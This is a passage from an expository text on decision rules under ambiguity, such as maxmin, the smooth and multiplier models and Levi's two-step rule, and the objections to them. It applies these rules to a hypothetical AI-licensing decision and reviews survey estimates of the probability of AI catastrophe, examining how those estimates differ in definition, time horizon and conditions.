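Ambiguity attitude cannot always be fully separated from the set of relevant priors. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi identify the relevant priors from a person's choices. θ does not affect this set when φ is exponential, as above, but the set grows with aversion when φ is a power function, another common choice. In their savings example, Ann saves 78% of her wealth and Bob, who has a more concave φ, saves 52%. But Bob's relevant priors also span a wider range, 27% to 73% rather than Ann's 30% to 70%. Chloe,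 who has Bob's φ and Ann's range, saves 65%, so attitude alone explains only about half of the gap between Ann and Bob.

A more basic objection is that second-order weights undermine the case for using a set of priors, which was that nobody could say which one was right. If the regulator can say that the 5% prior has a 4.1% chance of being right, the regulator can also average the two priors to get 0.3%, and a Bayesian will ask why the calculation does not stop there. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a person may have the weights and still trust them less than known odds. Their example is a manager who consults several experts. The manager might guess that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but regard this as a much weaker basis for action than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so act more cautiously.

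This is a fair description of how people feel about expert advice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The model assumes that people follow expected utility when they bet on which prior is right, so it allows ambiguity about the states but not about the priors. Someone who has no idea how many black balls are in an urn may also have no idea how likely each number is.

The weights are easier to defend if data could eventually show which prior is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a foundation for the special case where the decision maker believes this. A person can then think of μ as odds on a question that has an answer. That is reasonable for an urn or a machine that will run thousands of times, but much less so for a single release of an AI system. If no catastrophe follows, the result fits a probability of 0.1% and one of 5%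 almost equally well, so it can't settle which figure was right.

### Variational and multiplier rules

The maxmin rule treats every prior as either fully admissible or completely excluded, so a probability of 5% counts and one of 5.1% does not. The variational rule, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006, replaces this sharp boundary with a penalty:

V(f) = min over all p of [expected utility of f under p + c(p)]

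The penalty c(p) is zero for the most plausible priors and rises for less plausible ones. An implausible prior determines an option's value only if the option does so badly under it that the loss outweighs the penalty. Lower penalties mean more caution. If c(p) is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule is the same as maxmin over that set.

A whole penalty function is a lot to ask of a user. The multiplier rule of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who developed it for macroeconomics, reduces the task to choosing one reference model q and one number λ. The penalty is λ times the relative entropy of p with respect to q:

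c(p) = λ × Σ p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s))

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A low λ makes departures from the reference model cheap, and so expresses a greater fear that the model is wrong. The minimum has a convenient solution:

V(f) = −λ × ln(Σ q(s) × exp(−u(f(s))/λ))

With 0.3% as the reference probability of danger, the regulator switches from release to testing when λ falls below about 1,490. At that point, the probability that determines the value of release is 0.59%, roughly twice the reference figure. The regulator prohibits the system when λ falls below about 23. None of the earlier rules leads to prohibition with the range from 0.1% to 5%, but the multiplier rule can because it has no upper limit on the probabilities it considers.

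Few people would have an intuition for whether their λ is closer to 1,490 or 23. Economists often set λ based on how easily data could distinguish the reference model from the alternatives, but this method requires data.

Awkwardly, the solution above ranks options exactly as expected utility would with the prior q and a more risk-averse utility function, −exp(−u/λ). In the licensing example, an observer could not tell a regulator who distrusts the 0.3% from one who accepts it and is more averse to risk. Similarly, if the reference model gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of one third, the rule values bets on red and black equally. To get the choices people usually make, the user has to keep the known odds on red separate from the odds in doubt.

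The choice of reference model can also exclude a catastrophe from the analysis. If q gives the catastrophe a probability of zero, relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on every distribution that gives it a positive probability, whatever the value of λ. This is a serious weakness for precaution, since the catastrophe that worries people may be one that the standard model leaves out.

### Models that are all wrong

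The rules so far mostly assume that the right distribution is somewhere in the set, or at least close to a single reference model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Their decision maker has a set Q of "structured" models, each with some scientific motivation, but suspects that all of them are wrong. A policy maker with several rival climate models would be in this position. The decision maker therefore also considers "unstructured" distributions, which have no theory behind them, and penalises each one by its distance from the nearest structured model:

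V(f) = min over all p of [expected utility of f under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q)]

With relative entropy as the distance, this amounts to applying the multiplier rule to each structured model and taking the lowest result. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret maxmin as the attitude of someone who worries about which model is right but not about whether all of them are wrong.

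This makes their main rule more cautious than maxmin, which can change the licensing decision. Suppose Q contains 0.1% and 5%. The maxmin regulator tests, because testing is worth 0.7 at 5%. Under the main rule, the value of testing becomes negative when λ falls below about 410, and the regulator prohibits the system. The probability that determines this result is about 6.4%, higher than either estimate. Because 5% is close to the threshold of 5.66%, a modest doubt about that estimate is enough to change the decision.

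Their argument for the rule uses two rankings. The first ranks one option above another only if it is better under every structured model, after allowing for errors in each, so it leaves many pairs of options unranked. The second ranks every pair, because the person has to choose. An axiom called caution connects the two by requiring the person to take a sure option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking favors the uncertain one. Most of the precaution comes from this axiom, and a critic of precaution would reject it at once because it favors the sure option without justifying that preference.

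Dropping the caution axiom allows less extreme rules. One of them computes each option's multiplier value under every structured model, then combines these values as the smooth model does, with second-order weights and a concave function. It has separate parameters for distrust of the models and distrust of the weights. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if both kinds of distrust disappear, and to the main rule if distrust of the weights becomes extreme.

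The weights then need a new interpretation, since a model that is certainly wrong can't have a 4.1% chance of being right. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest treating a weight as the probability that a model is the best available approximation to the truth. This interpretation is coherent, but it doesn't make the weights easier to find.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

The choice among Ellsberg's rule, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model makes little difference to the licensing decision. Release does so badly at 5% that even slight ambiguity aversion leads to testing.

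| Rule | What the user supplies besides utilities | Release gives way to testing | Testing gives way to prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's rule | Set, best estimate, confidence ρ | Weight on worst case above 3% | Never |
| Alpha-maxmin | Set, α | α above 0.07 | Never |
| Smooth model | Priors, second-order weights, φ | θ above 0.02 | Never |
| Multiplier rule | Reference model, λ | λ below 1,490 | λ below 23 |

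The rules differ much more in how they treat outliers. Suppose one more forecaster puts the danger at 50%. Testing has an expected utility of −47 at that figure, so the maxmin regulator prohibits the system. A regulator using Ellsberg's rule or alpha-maxmin does the same once the weight on the worst case exceeds about 11%. In the smooth model, the regulator can give the added forecaster a second-order weight of 0.1%. With θ = 0.03, the value of testing then falls only from 5.67 to 5.54, and testing remains the best option. But the value of release falls from 4.64 to about −265, because the exponential function magnifies very large losses. The smooth model therefore treats an outlier sensibly only if the user can defend both the small weight and the shape of φ at losses far larger than any on which people have tested their own attitudes.

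If the evidence gives firm bounds but no information about what lies between them, as with an urn or buildings whose collapses may be correlated, maxmin or alpha-maxmin is the natural choice. An alpha below 1 needs its own justification, since the bounds provide none. Ellsberg's rule is better when informed people broadly agree on a starting estimate but know it rests on thin evidence. Someone who has a well-tested model but doubts its details can use the multiplier rule, provided the model already allows for the disaster in question. The smooth model is suitable when rival models have track records, particularly if new data will help decide between them. The rule for misspecified models is worth its extra complexity when several serious models exist and all are known to be crude.

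Estimates of AI catastrophe don't fit any of these cases well. There is no tested reference model for the multiplier rule, and no record of similar events that could justify second-order weights. A best estimate is easier to produce, but people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too. A regulator could start with maxmin, which needs only a set of probabilities. It could then apply Ellsberg's rule with several best estimates to find how much weight on the worst case would change the decision. If everyone involved would accept a weight well above that point, the regulator can act without settling which rule is correct.

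## Testing whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Critics think the usual urn choices are a mistake, even when the rule behind them is moderate. If they are right, a regulator who tests a system only because 5% is in the set of priors makes the same mistake at higher stakes. Some objections concern choices over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), for example, argue that ambiguity-averse people will respond to sunk costs and avoid information. Other objections apply even if a person decides only once and learns nothing new.

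### The sure-thing principle

The oldest objection to ambiguity aversion is that the urn choices violate the sure-thing principle, under which the shared payment on yellow should not affect a choice between red and black.

Ambiguity-averse people reply that the payment matters because it hedges a bet on black. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, develop this reply for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities of two states. This person is indifferent between betting on one state and betting on the other only because they have no reason to prefer either, so they can sensibly prefer an equal mixture of the two bets. By contrast, if they could prove that one bet was at least as good as the other, the proof would also apply to mixtures of each bet with a third option.

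Nehring (2016) thinks that rejecting an axiom is too weak a defence of ambiguity aversion. It gives Ellsberg's respondents a "friendly pat on the shoulder", but does not distinguish a reasoned response to ambiguity from an arbitrary dislike of certain kinds of gamble.

Bradley (2015) offers a positive reason for the choices. He treats the chance of a prize as valuable in itself, with diminishing marginal utility. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold no black balls or 60, and a chance x of winning is worth √x. Bets I to IV are then worth about 0.58, 0.41, 0.79 and 0.82, which gives the usual choices. These choices don't violate the sure-thing principle, because the outcomes are now chances of winning, and bets I and II no longer share an outcome under either composition of the urn. The calculation is the same as in the smooth model, with the square root as φ. But Bradley has to give up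 the standard view that a 50% chance of a prize is worth half as much as the prize. A critic can also ask why someone who only wants the money should care about the chance for its own sake.

### Raiffa's coin toss

Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own urn choices, answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument about a fair coin. Suppose you bet on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds b black balls, your chance of winning is

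1/2 × b/90 + 1/2 × (60 − b)/90 = 30/90

This is the same as the chance of drawing red, so anyone who can choose the colour can get known odds from the ambiguous part of the urn and has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red.

The coin can also be used to show a conflict between the usual choices. One plan is to take bet I on heads and bet IV on tails. Another is to take bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone with the usual preferences should prefer the first plan, since it gives them the bet they prefer however the coin lands. The table shows when each plan pays $100 for each colour of ball.

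| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I on heads, IV on tails | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| II on heads, III on tails | Tails | Heads | Tails |

For every colour, both plans give a 50% chance of $100, so it seems irrational to prefer one of them.

The maxmin rule gives different answers depending on which uncertainty comes first. If the person evaluates the bets separately for heads and tails, the first plan is worth 1/2, the average of 1/3 and 2/3, and the second is worth 1/6, the average of 0 and 1/3. If they evaluate the coin separately for each colour, both plans are worth 1/2. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that Raiffa assumes the second method. Someone who sees the coin land before the ball is drawn still faces an ambiguous bet, so they could reasonably use the first. In Saito's model, a number δ between 0 and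 1 measures how far a person believes that the coin removes the ambiguity. The second plan is then worth

δ × 1/2 + (1 − δ) × 1/6

Raiffa's argument works only if δ is 1. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* gives a reason why δ might be lower. If a coin decides whether you bet on warm weather in Athens or in Beijing, you have to think about two unfamiliar climates and still end up with an ambiguous bet on one of them.

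This reply is reasonable, but under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom, mixing can reduce ambiguity. Defenders of the axiom must therefore explain why tossing a coin helps after the draw but not before it, even though the chances for each colour are the same either way.

Saito also raises two practical problems. Ellsberg did not let people choose both the urn and the colour, so they could not have used the coin. And a person who slightly prefers red might not follow the coin toss if it comes up black.

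Even if Raiffa is right about the urn, tossing a coin to decide between release and testing does not help the regulator in the licensing example. Both options do badly if the system is dangerous, so mixing them provides no hedge. The coin toss has an expected utility of 8 − 558p, and its lowest value, −19.9, is the average of the two options' lowest values.

### Elga's two bets

Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that this evidence doesn't justify any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have one anyway.

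Elga describes two bets on some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that you will be offered A and then B, and that you will learn nothing about H in between. You care only about money, and each extra dollar matters equally to you. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to reject both.

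Now suppose your probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%. If p is the probability of H, the expected gains are

Bet A: 15 − 25p, with a lowest value of −5

Bet B: 25p − 10, with a lowest value of −7.5

Someone who applies the maxmin rule to each bet separately will reject both and forgo a guaranteed $5. Nobody with a single probability p would reject both, because A is attractive whenever p is below 60% and B whenever p is above 40%.

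One response Elga considers is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which makes a ticket paying $100 if H is true worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is strange that it should support an exact price. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, but that is like becoming more confident of rain because you put on a raincoat. A third is to require that the second choice fit with the first. Elga objects that someone who has rejected A faces the same consequences from B as someone who was never offered A, so the same choices about B should be rational for both.

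A simpler solution for someone using the maxmin rule is to look ahead. If you accept A, adding B turns an ambiguous position into a certain $5, so you will accept B too. If you reject A, you will reject B and end with nothing. You should therefore accept both. Someone who rejects both is mistakenly evaluating measures one at a time instead of as a package. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* also defends imprecise probabilities, arguing that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, likewise denies that Elga has established his conclusion. A newer argument by Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, does work against people who look ahead, but only if they learn something between choices.

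Elga's point about exact prices is harder to answer. A maxmin user with this range of 10% to 80% would pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket and would want at least $80 to issue one. The gap between the prices reflects the ambiguity, but each price is exact, and it is hard to see why the evidence should support a lower bound of 10% rather than 9%. However, Elga's claim is only about perfect rationality, and he allows in a footnote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory could still guide people who are not perfectly rational, including regulators.

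### The charge of bias

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argues in a series of posts that ambiguity aversion in people is a bias. He thinks much of what looks like ambiguity aversion has other explanations. If a bookmaker offers you even odds on a tennis match between players you have never heard of, the bookmaker may know which player is better, in which case refusing the bet is sensible under expected utility. People may also refuse because they are averse to risk, or because they dread sitting through a match when they know they have lost the bet.

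In the last post, *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that the maxmin rule is not even cautious. He imagines two boxes, each with two drawers, and you must choose a drawer without knowing which box you face. Drawer B pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1000, but in the worse box its small chance of a large win gives it a higher expected value than B. Most people would choose B, but the maxmin rule selects A if utility is measured in dollars. The rule applies worst-case reasoning only to which box you face, and within that box it ranks the drawers by expected value, however risky they are.

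Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would turn down a bet that pays $101 on 999 faces of a thousand-sided die and loses $898 on the other, even if refusing cost him a dollar of expected money. If the same amounts were in utilities instead of dollars, he would accept, because utilities already include how bad the loss feels.

A maxmin user can put this kind of caution into the utilities too, and would then avoid drawer A. So the example shows that the rule guards only against ambiguity, not that it is irrational. In the licensing example, a maxmin regulator who knew that the probability of danger was exactly 0.4% would release the system. Utilities alone cannot produce the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn.

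Soares also objects that the rule divides uncertainty arbitrarily into two kinds. Suppose a tennis match is already over and you have no idea who won. If your set contains only the probabilities 0 and 1, you would refuse to back either player even at odds of a billion to one. This is a good objection to extreme sets, but with a range from 10% to 90%, you would back either player at anything better than nine to one. The objection still gives defenders more reason to explain where the set comes from.

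He concedes that the rule may be a useful heuristic for people, who tend to be overconfident and to neglect bad outcomes. If so, a regulator could use it to correct for these errors without believing that ambiguity matters in itself. The right amount of caution would then depend on how overconfident the regulator's experts usually are.

### Objective and subjective rationality

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler defend ambiguity aversion because they think a rational person's beliefs should be justified by evidence as well as consistent. Someone who settles on 45% for the toothpaste satisfies Savage's postulates, but can't say why the figure is not 30%. Isaac Levi, a philosopher whom Elga quotes, similarly thought that an exact judgement on poor evidence could be "unwarranted and arbitrary". If so, refusing to name a single prior can be more rational than naming one. But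 people still have to act, and this argument doesn't establish how they should.

Gilboa and colleagues (2010) fill this gap by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if you can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince you that it is wrong. As in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the objective ranking of options is partial and the subjective ranking is complete. Option f ranks objectively at least as high as g only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set.

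In the licensing example, with a range from 0.1% to 5%, testing is objectively better than prohibition because its expected utility is positive throughout the range. Release can't be ranked against either option, since it is better than testing only below 0.44% and better than prohibition only below about 0.99%.

Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the subjective ranking to respect every objective preference. Caution, as before, favours a sure option unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. Together with standard conditions on each ranking, they imply that the person follows the maxmin rule with the same set of priors. In the licensing example, these two conditions are almost enough to determine the order. Consistency ranks testing above prohibition, and caution ranks prohibition, a sure option, at least as high as release, so testing comes first.

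This account helps answer the complaint that the maxmin rule counts pessimistic estimates twice, because the objective ranking contains no average in which those estimates could already have counted. But the account relies on the caution condition, which Gilboa and colleagues admit is demanding. Without it, a person could use a smaller set of priors, or even a single prior from the original set. A regulator who relies only on the 0.3% estimate and releases the system never contradicts the objective ranking. The account shows that the maxmin rule is a defensible way to complete the ranking, but not that expected utility is irrational.

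### Risk avoidance as another foundation

Precaution does not have to depend on ambiguity. The foundation that Buchak prefers is risk avoidance, or extra weight on bad scenarios even when their probabilities are known. As Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains, her theory adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. For an option with two outcomes, the value is

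(utility of worse outcome) + r(probability of better outcome) × (difference in utility)

If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the person gives less weight to the chance of the better outcome. Suppose the regulator knows that the probability of danger is exactly 0.3%. Then r(0.997) is about 0.994, and the values are

Release: −1000 + 0.994 × 1010 ≈ 3.9

Test first: −100 + 0.994 × 106 ≈ 5.4

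The risk-avoidant regulator tests the system even though none of the probabilities are ambiguous. A maxmin regulator with the same information would have a single prior and would release the system. Ambiguity aversion can support precaution only while probabilities are missing, whereas risk avoidance can support it when they are known, because it weights them.

The two attitudes can also support the same choice for different reasons. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* shows that either can be a good reason to split a donation between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

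Buchak prefers risk avoidance because she thinks it identifies the facts that should matter to supporters of the precautionary principle. This is persuasive for people who worry mainly about how bad a catastrophe would be, but it fits less well with official statements such as Principle 15, which explicitly mentions a lack of scientific certainty. Risk avoidance also faces the first objection to ambiguity aversion, that it violates the sure-thing principle. In the Allais paradox, many people violate that principle even though they know every probability, and Buchak's theory allows them to. Someone who thinks rationality requires the sure-thing principle will therefore reject both risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion as foundations for precaution.

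### The theorems of Peterson and Stewart

Even if some form of precaution is rational, it can still be formalized badly. In 2006, Martin Peterson proved that several precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other plausible conditions. Critics replied that he assumed people could compare all likelihoods and all outcomes, which they often can't do when precaution matters. Stewart removes both assumptions. In his version, one event is at least as likely as another if every prior in a set makes it at least as probable, so some pairs of events have no ranking. He also describes only which options are acceptable in a given choice, which does not require a complete ranking of outcomes.

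Stewart's first theorem concerns the version of the principle that ranks options only by how likely they are to end in catastrophe. This version conflicts with a condition called covariance, under which an option improves when a better outcome is moved to a more likely event and a worse one to a less likely event. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of a serious catastrophe and a 2% chance of a much worse one, while another has these chances reversed. The total chance of catastrophe is 3% for both, so either option is acceptable under the principle, but only the second is acceptable under covariance.

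Stewart's second theorem uses a weaker principle, which applies only when each option has a single catastrophic outcome and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. If neither is negligibly unlikely, people should reject an option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Under the conflicting condition, called Archimedean, there is at least one exception, a pair of options with the same possible outcomes, none negligibly unlikely, where the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The principle rules out any such exception, so the contradiction is almost immediate. The theorem is interesting because the condition is so weak. The philosopher Daniel Steel had objected that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, exactly how much extra benefit would offset a higher chance of catastrophe, but Stewart's condition needs no exact offset.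 Defenders of the principle would have to deny that any benefit could make up for the extra danger.

The maxmin rule avoids both contradictions because it does not satisfy either principle in general. It takes the severity of each catastrophe into account, so it need not treat the two options with a 3% chance as equal. It also allows benefits to compensate for danger. Consider two options that could each bring a large benefit worth 100, no change worth 0 or a catastrophe worth −1000:

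| Option | Chance of benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 1% to 2% | −19 |
| Bold | 90% | 3% to 4% | 50 |

The rule chooses the bold option, though every prior makes that option more likely to end in catastrophe. If the catastrophe were worth −10,000, the lowest expected utilities would be −199 for the cautious option and −310 for the bold one, so the rule would choose the cautious option. Stewart notes that the rule could always satisfy the weaker principle if "sufficiently more likely" meant likely enough to lower an option's worst expected utility below the other's. But then the principle would add nothing to the rule.

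The theorems therefore count against rules that rank options by the likelihood of catastrophe, but not against maxmin expected utility. They also show that anyone who adopts the maxmin rule accepts trade-offs that some supporters of precaution want to forbid.

### Levi's two-step rule

Stewart, drawing on Levi, suggests keeping trade-offs and precaution apart by applying them in order. The first step keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. The second step applies the maxmin rule to those options. This limits precaution to choices between options that some admissible prior supports, which may make it acceptable to people who otherwise favour expected utility.

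The first step of Levi's rule can change the result when options hedge one another. Suppose you can bet on red or black from an urn whose mix is completely unknown, or take a known 49% chance of the same prize. The maxmin rule selects the known chance. Levi's rule eliminates it, because under any prior either red or black has a chance of at least 50%. Raiffa likewise argued that a person who can choose the colour should not pay to avoid the unknown urn.

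If black is not available, however, the known chance is best under every prior that puts red below 49%, so it passes the first step and is chosen at the second. Red is therefore acceptable when black is available but unacceptable when black is removed. Many decision theorists would regard this as a defect, since nothing about red has changed.

In the licensing example, the first step does not change the choice. Release has the highest expected utility at probabilities below 0.44%, and testing has the highest from 0.44% to 5%, so the rule eliminates only prohibition and then selects testing. In general, if every option does worst under the same prior, the maxmin choice is the best option under that prior, so the first step does not eliminate it.

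Paul Bartha and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility. This suits those who think precaution should come first, but it could mean giving up enormous benefits for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Levi's order also has a weakness, because a single prior is enough to keep an option in contention. If the regulator adds an estimate of 50% to the set, prohibition passes the first step and is chosen at the second, however doubtful that estimate is.

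## Collecting estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

The licensing example uses an invented range of 0.1% to 5%. Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 0% to 100%, and under the maxmin rule the highest estimate could alone determine the decision. Before building a set of priors from such figures, an analyst needs to know which event each one refers to, who gave it and how much those who gave it disagreed.

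### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

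Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

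In September, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to four leading AI models and published the median of their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Two other sets of estimates concern extinction or disempowerment. One comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The other comes from 241 language models, which Kauk questioned in November and reported on in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

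| Who answered, and when | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | |
| The same, if progress is slow | The same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | |
| The same, if progress is rapid | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% | |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | |
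| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | | | 25% | |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | | | | 10% |

All the figures are medians, and individual researchers have publicly given much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

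Some surveys measure attitudes rather than probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. An analyst can't convert this share into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want to slow down at a 1% chance and another only at 30%.

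### Disagreement within each group

A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree, which matters most for a set of priors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Kauk later put one of its questions to the language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

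The mean (16.2%) is far above the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. In the licensing example, using the median as the single probability would lead to testing, while using the mean would lead to prohibition, so even the choice of average could change the decision.

Smaller and more selective groups also disagree widely. The summit attendees' median estimate was 25%, with the middle half of estimates between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2023, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the seven people who answered zero.

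The language models agreed much more closely, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their estimates probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment training. If so, the 241 models' estimates are far from independent. However, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, about 13% at the top of the price range compared with 7% at the bottom.

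Estimates from the four AI models that the institute questioned ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050. The argument for considering these estimates is better because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known, so the benchmark can't test predictions about 2050.

### Definition

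Two people can give different probabilities of AI catastrophe without disagreeing, because they may define catastrophe differently. In the 2023 tournament report, experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but 3% that it would reduce the population below 5,000. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Changing the definition therefore changed each group's median by a factor of four to six. The two groups also disagreed with each other, since the experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' under the first definition and about eight times under the second.

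Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* defines a catastrophic outcome in that study as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10% if business continued as usual. LEAP experts gave a 0.3% chance of an event by 2030 that would kill about 800 million people, and a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

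No one should think an event is more likely than a broader one that includes it. Rapid extinction would also count as the death of more than 10% of humanity over a longer period. Hubinger gives a higher figure for extinction than the LEAP experts give for that broader event, so the different definitions can't explain the gap. It should be at least as large if both had estimated the broader event.

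This test does not work for disempowerment, since people could lose control of their future without dying. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The attendees' 25% and the experts' 5% may therefore differ partly because the two groups took "disempowerment" to cover different outcomes. The summit question also did not mention AI, and at least one attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation.

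### Horizon

To compare forecasts with different end dates, an analyst can convert them to a yearly chance. If the chance is h in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h = 0.07%, this gives about 0.3% by the end of 2030, 1.7% by the end of 2050 and 5.1% by the end of 2100. These are close to the experts' medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5%, so the three medians imply roughly the same annual risk. Over ten years, the same rate gives 0.7%, and Hubinger's figure is at least 14 times that.

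The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which many people would reject. The four AI models' medians imply a risk of about 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% a year from then until 2050 and 0.14% a year afterwards. Someone who expects AI to overtake humans soon might put nearly all of the risk in the next decade. An analyst should therefore ask for forecasts for several end dates instead of converting a forecast from one date to another.

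Time horizons also get lost when people repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then gives the deadline as 2030. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median answer to the extinction question was 5% both with a hundred-year limit and with no limit. The researchers may have thought that any catastrophe would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

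### Conditions

Forecasts also depend on other assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve. LEAP experts' estimates for both 2050 and 2100 were five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Two experts could agree on the estimate for each scenario and still give different overall estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

It is tempting to work backwards from the medians to see how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If w is the probability of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the figures for 2050 require

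5%w + 1%(1 − w) = 2%

so w is 25%. The figures for 2100 give about 38%. But the scenarios describe AI in 2030 in both cases, so w should not depend on the date of the catastrophe. The mismatch may come from intermediate scenarios, or from the fact that the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Either way, an analyst who wants a coherent prior needs the answers of individual forecasters and not just the medians.

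Williams's 70% estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down. Someone who accepted it and thought there was a 50% chance of such inaction would have to put the overall probability of catastrophe at 35% or higher. To give a more precise figure, they would also need to estimate the probability of catastrophe if governments or companies did slow AI down.

An unconditional forecast includes a guess about what regulators will do. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. If forecasters give a low number because they expect precautions, a regulator can't use that number to show that precautions are unnecessary.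 The regulator needs a probability for the particular system under each option, rather than for all AI this century. The institute has begun to collect AI models' forecasts under different policies, but the surveys above do not provide such figures for an individual licence.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

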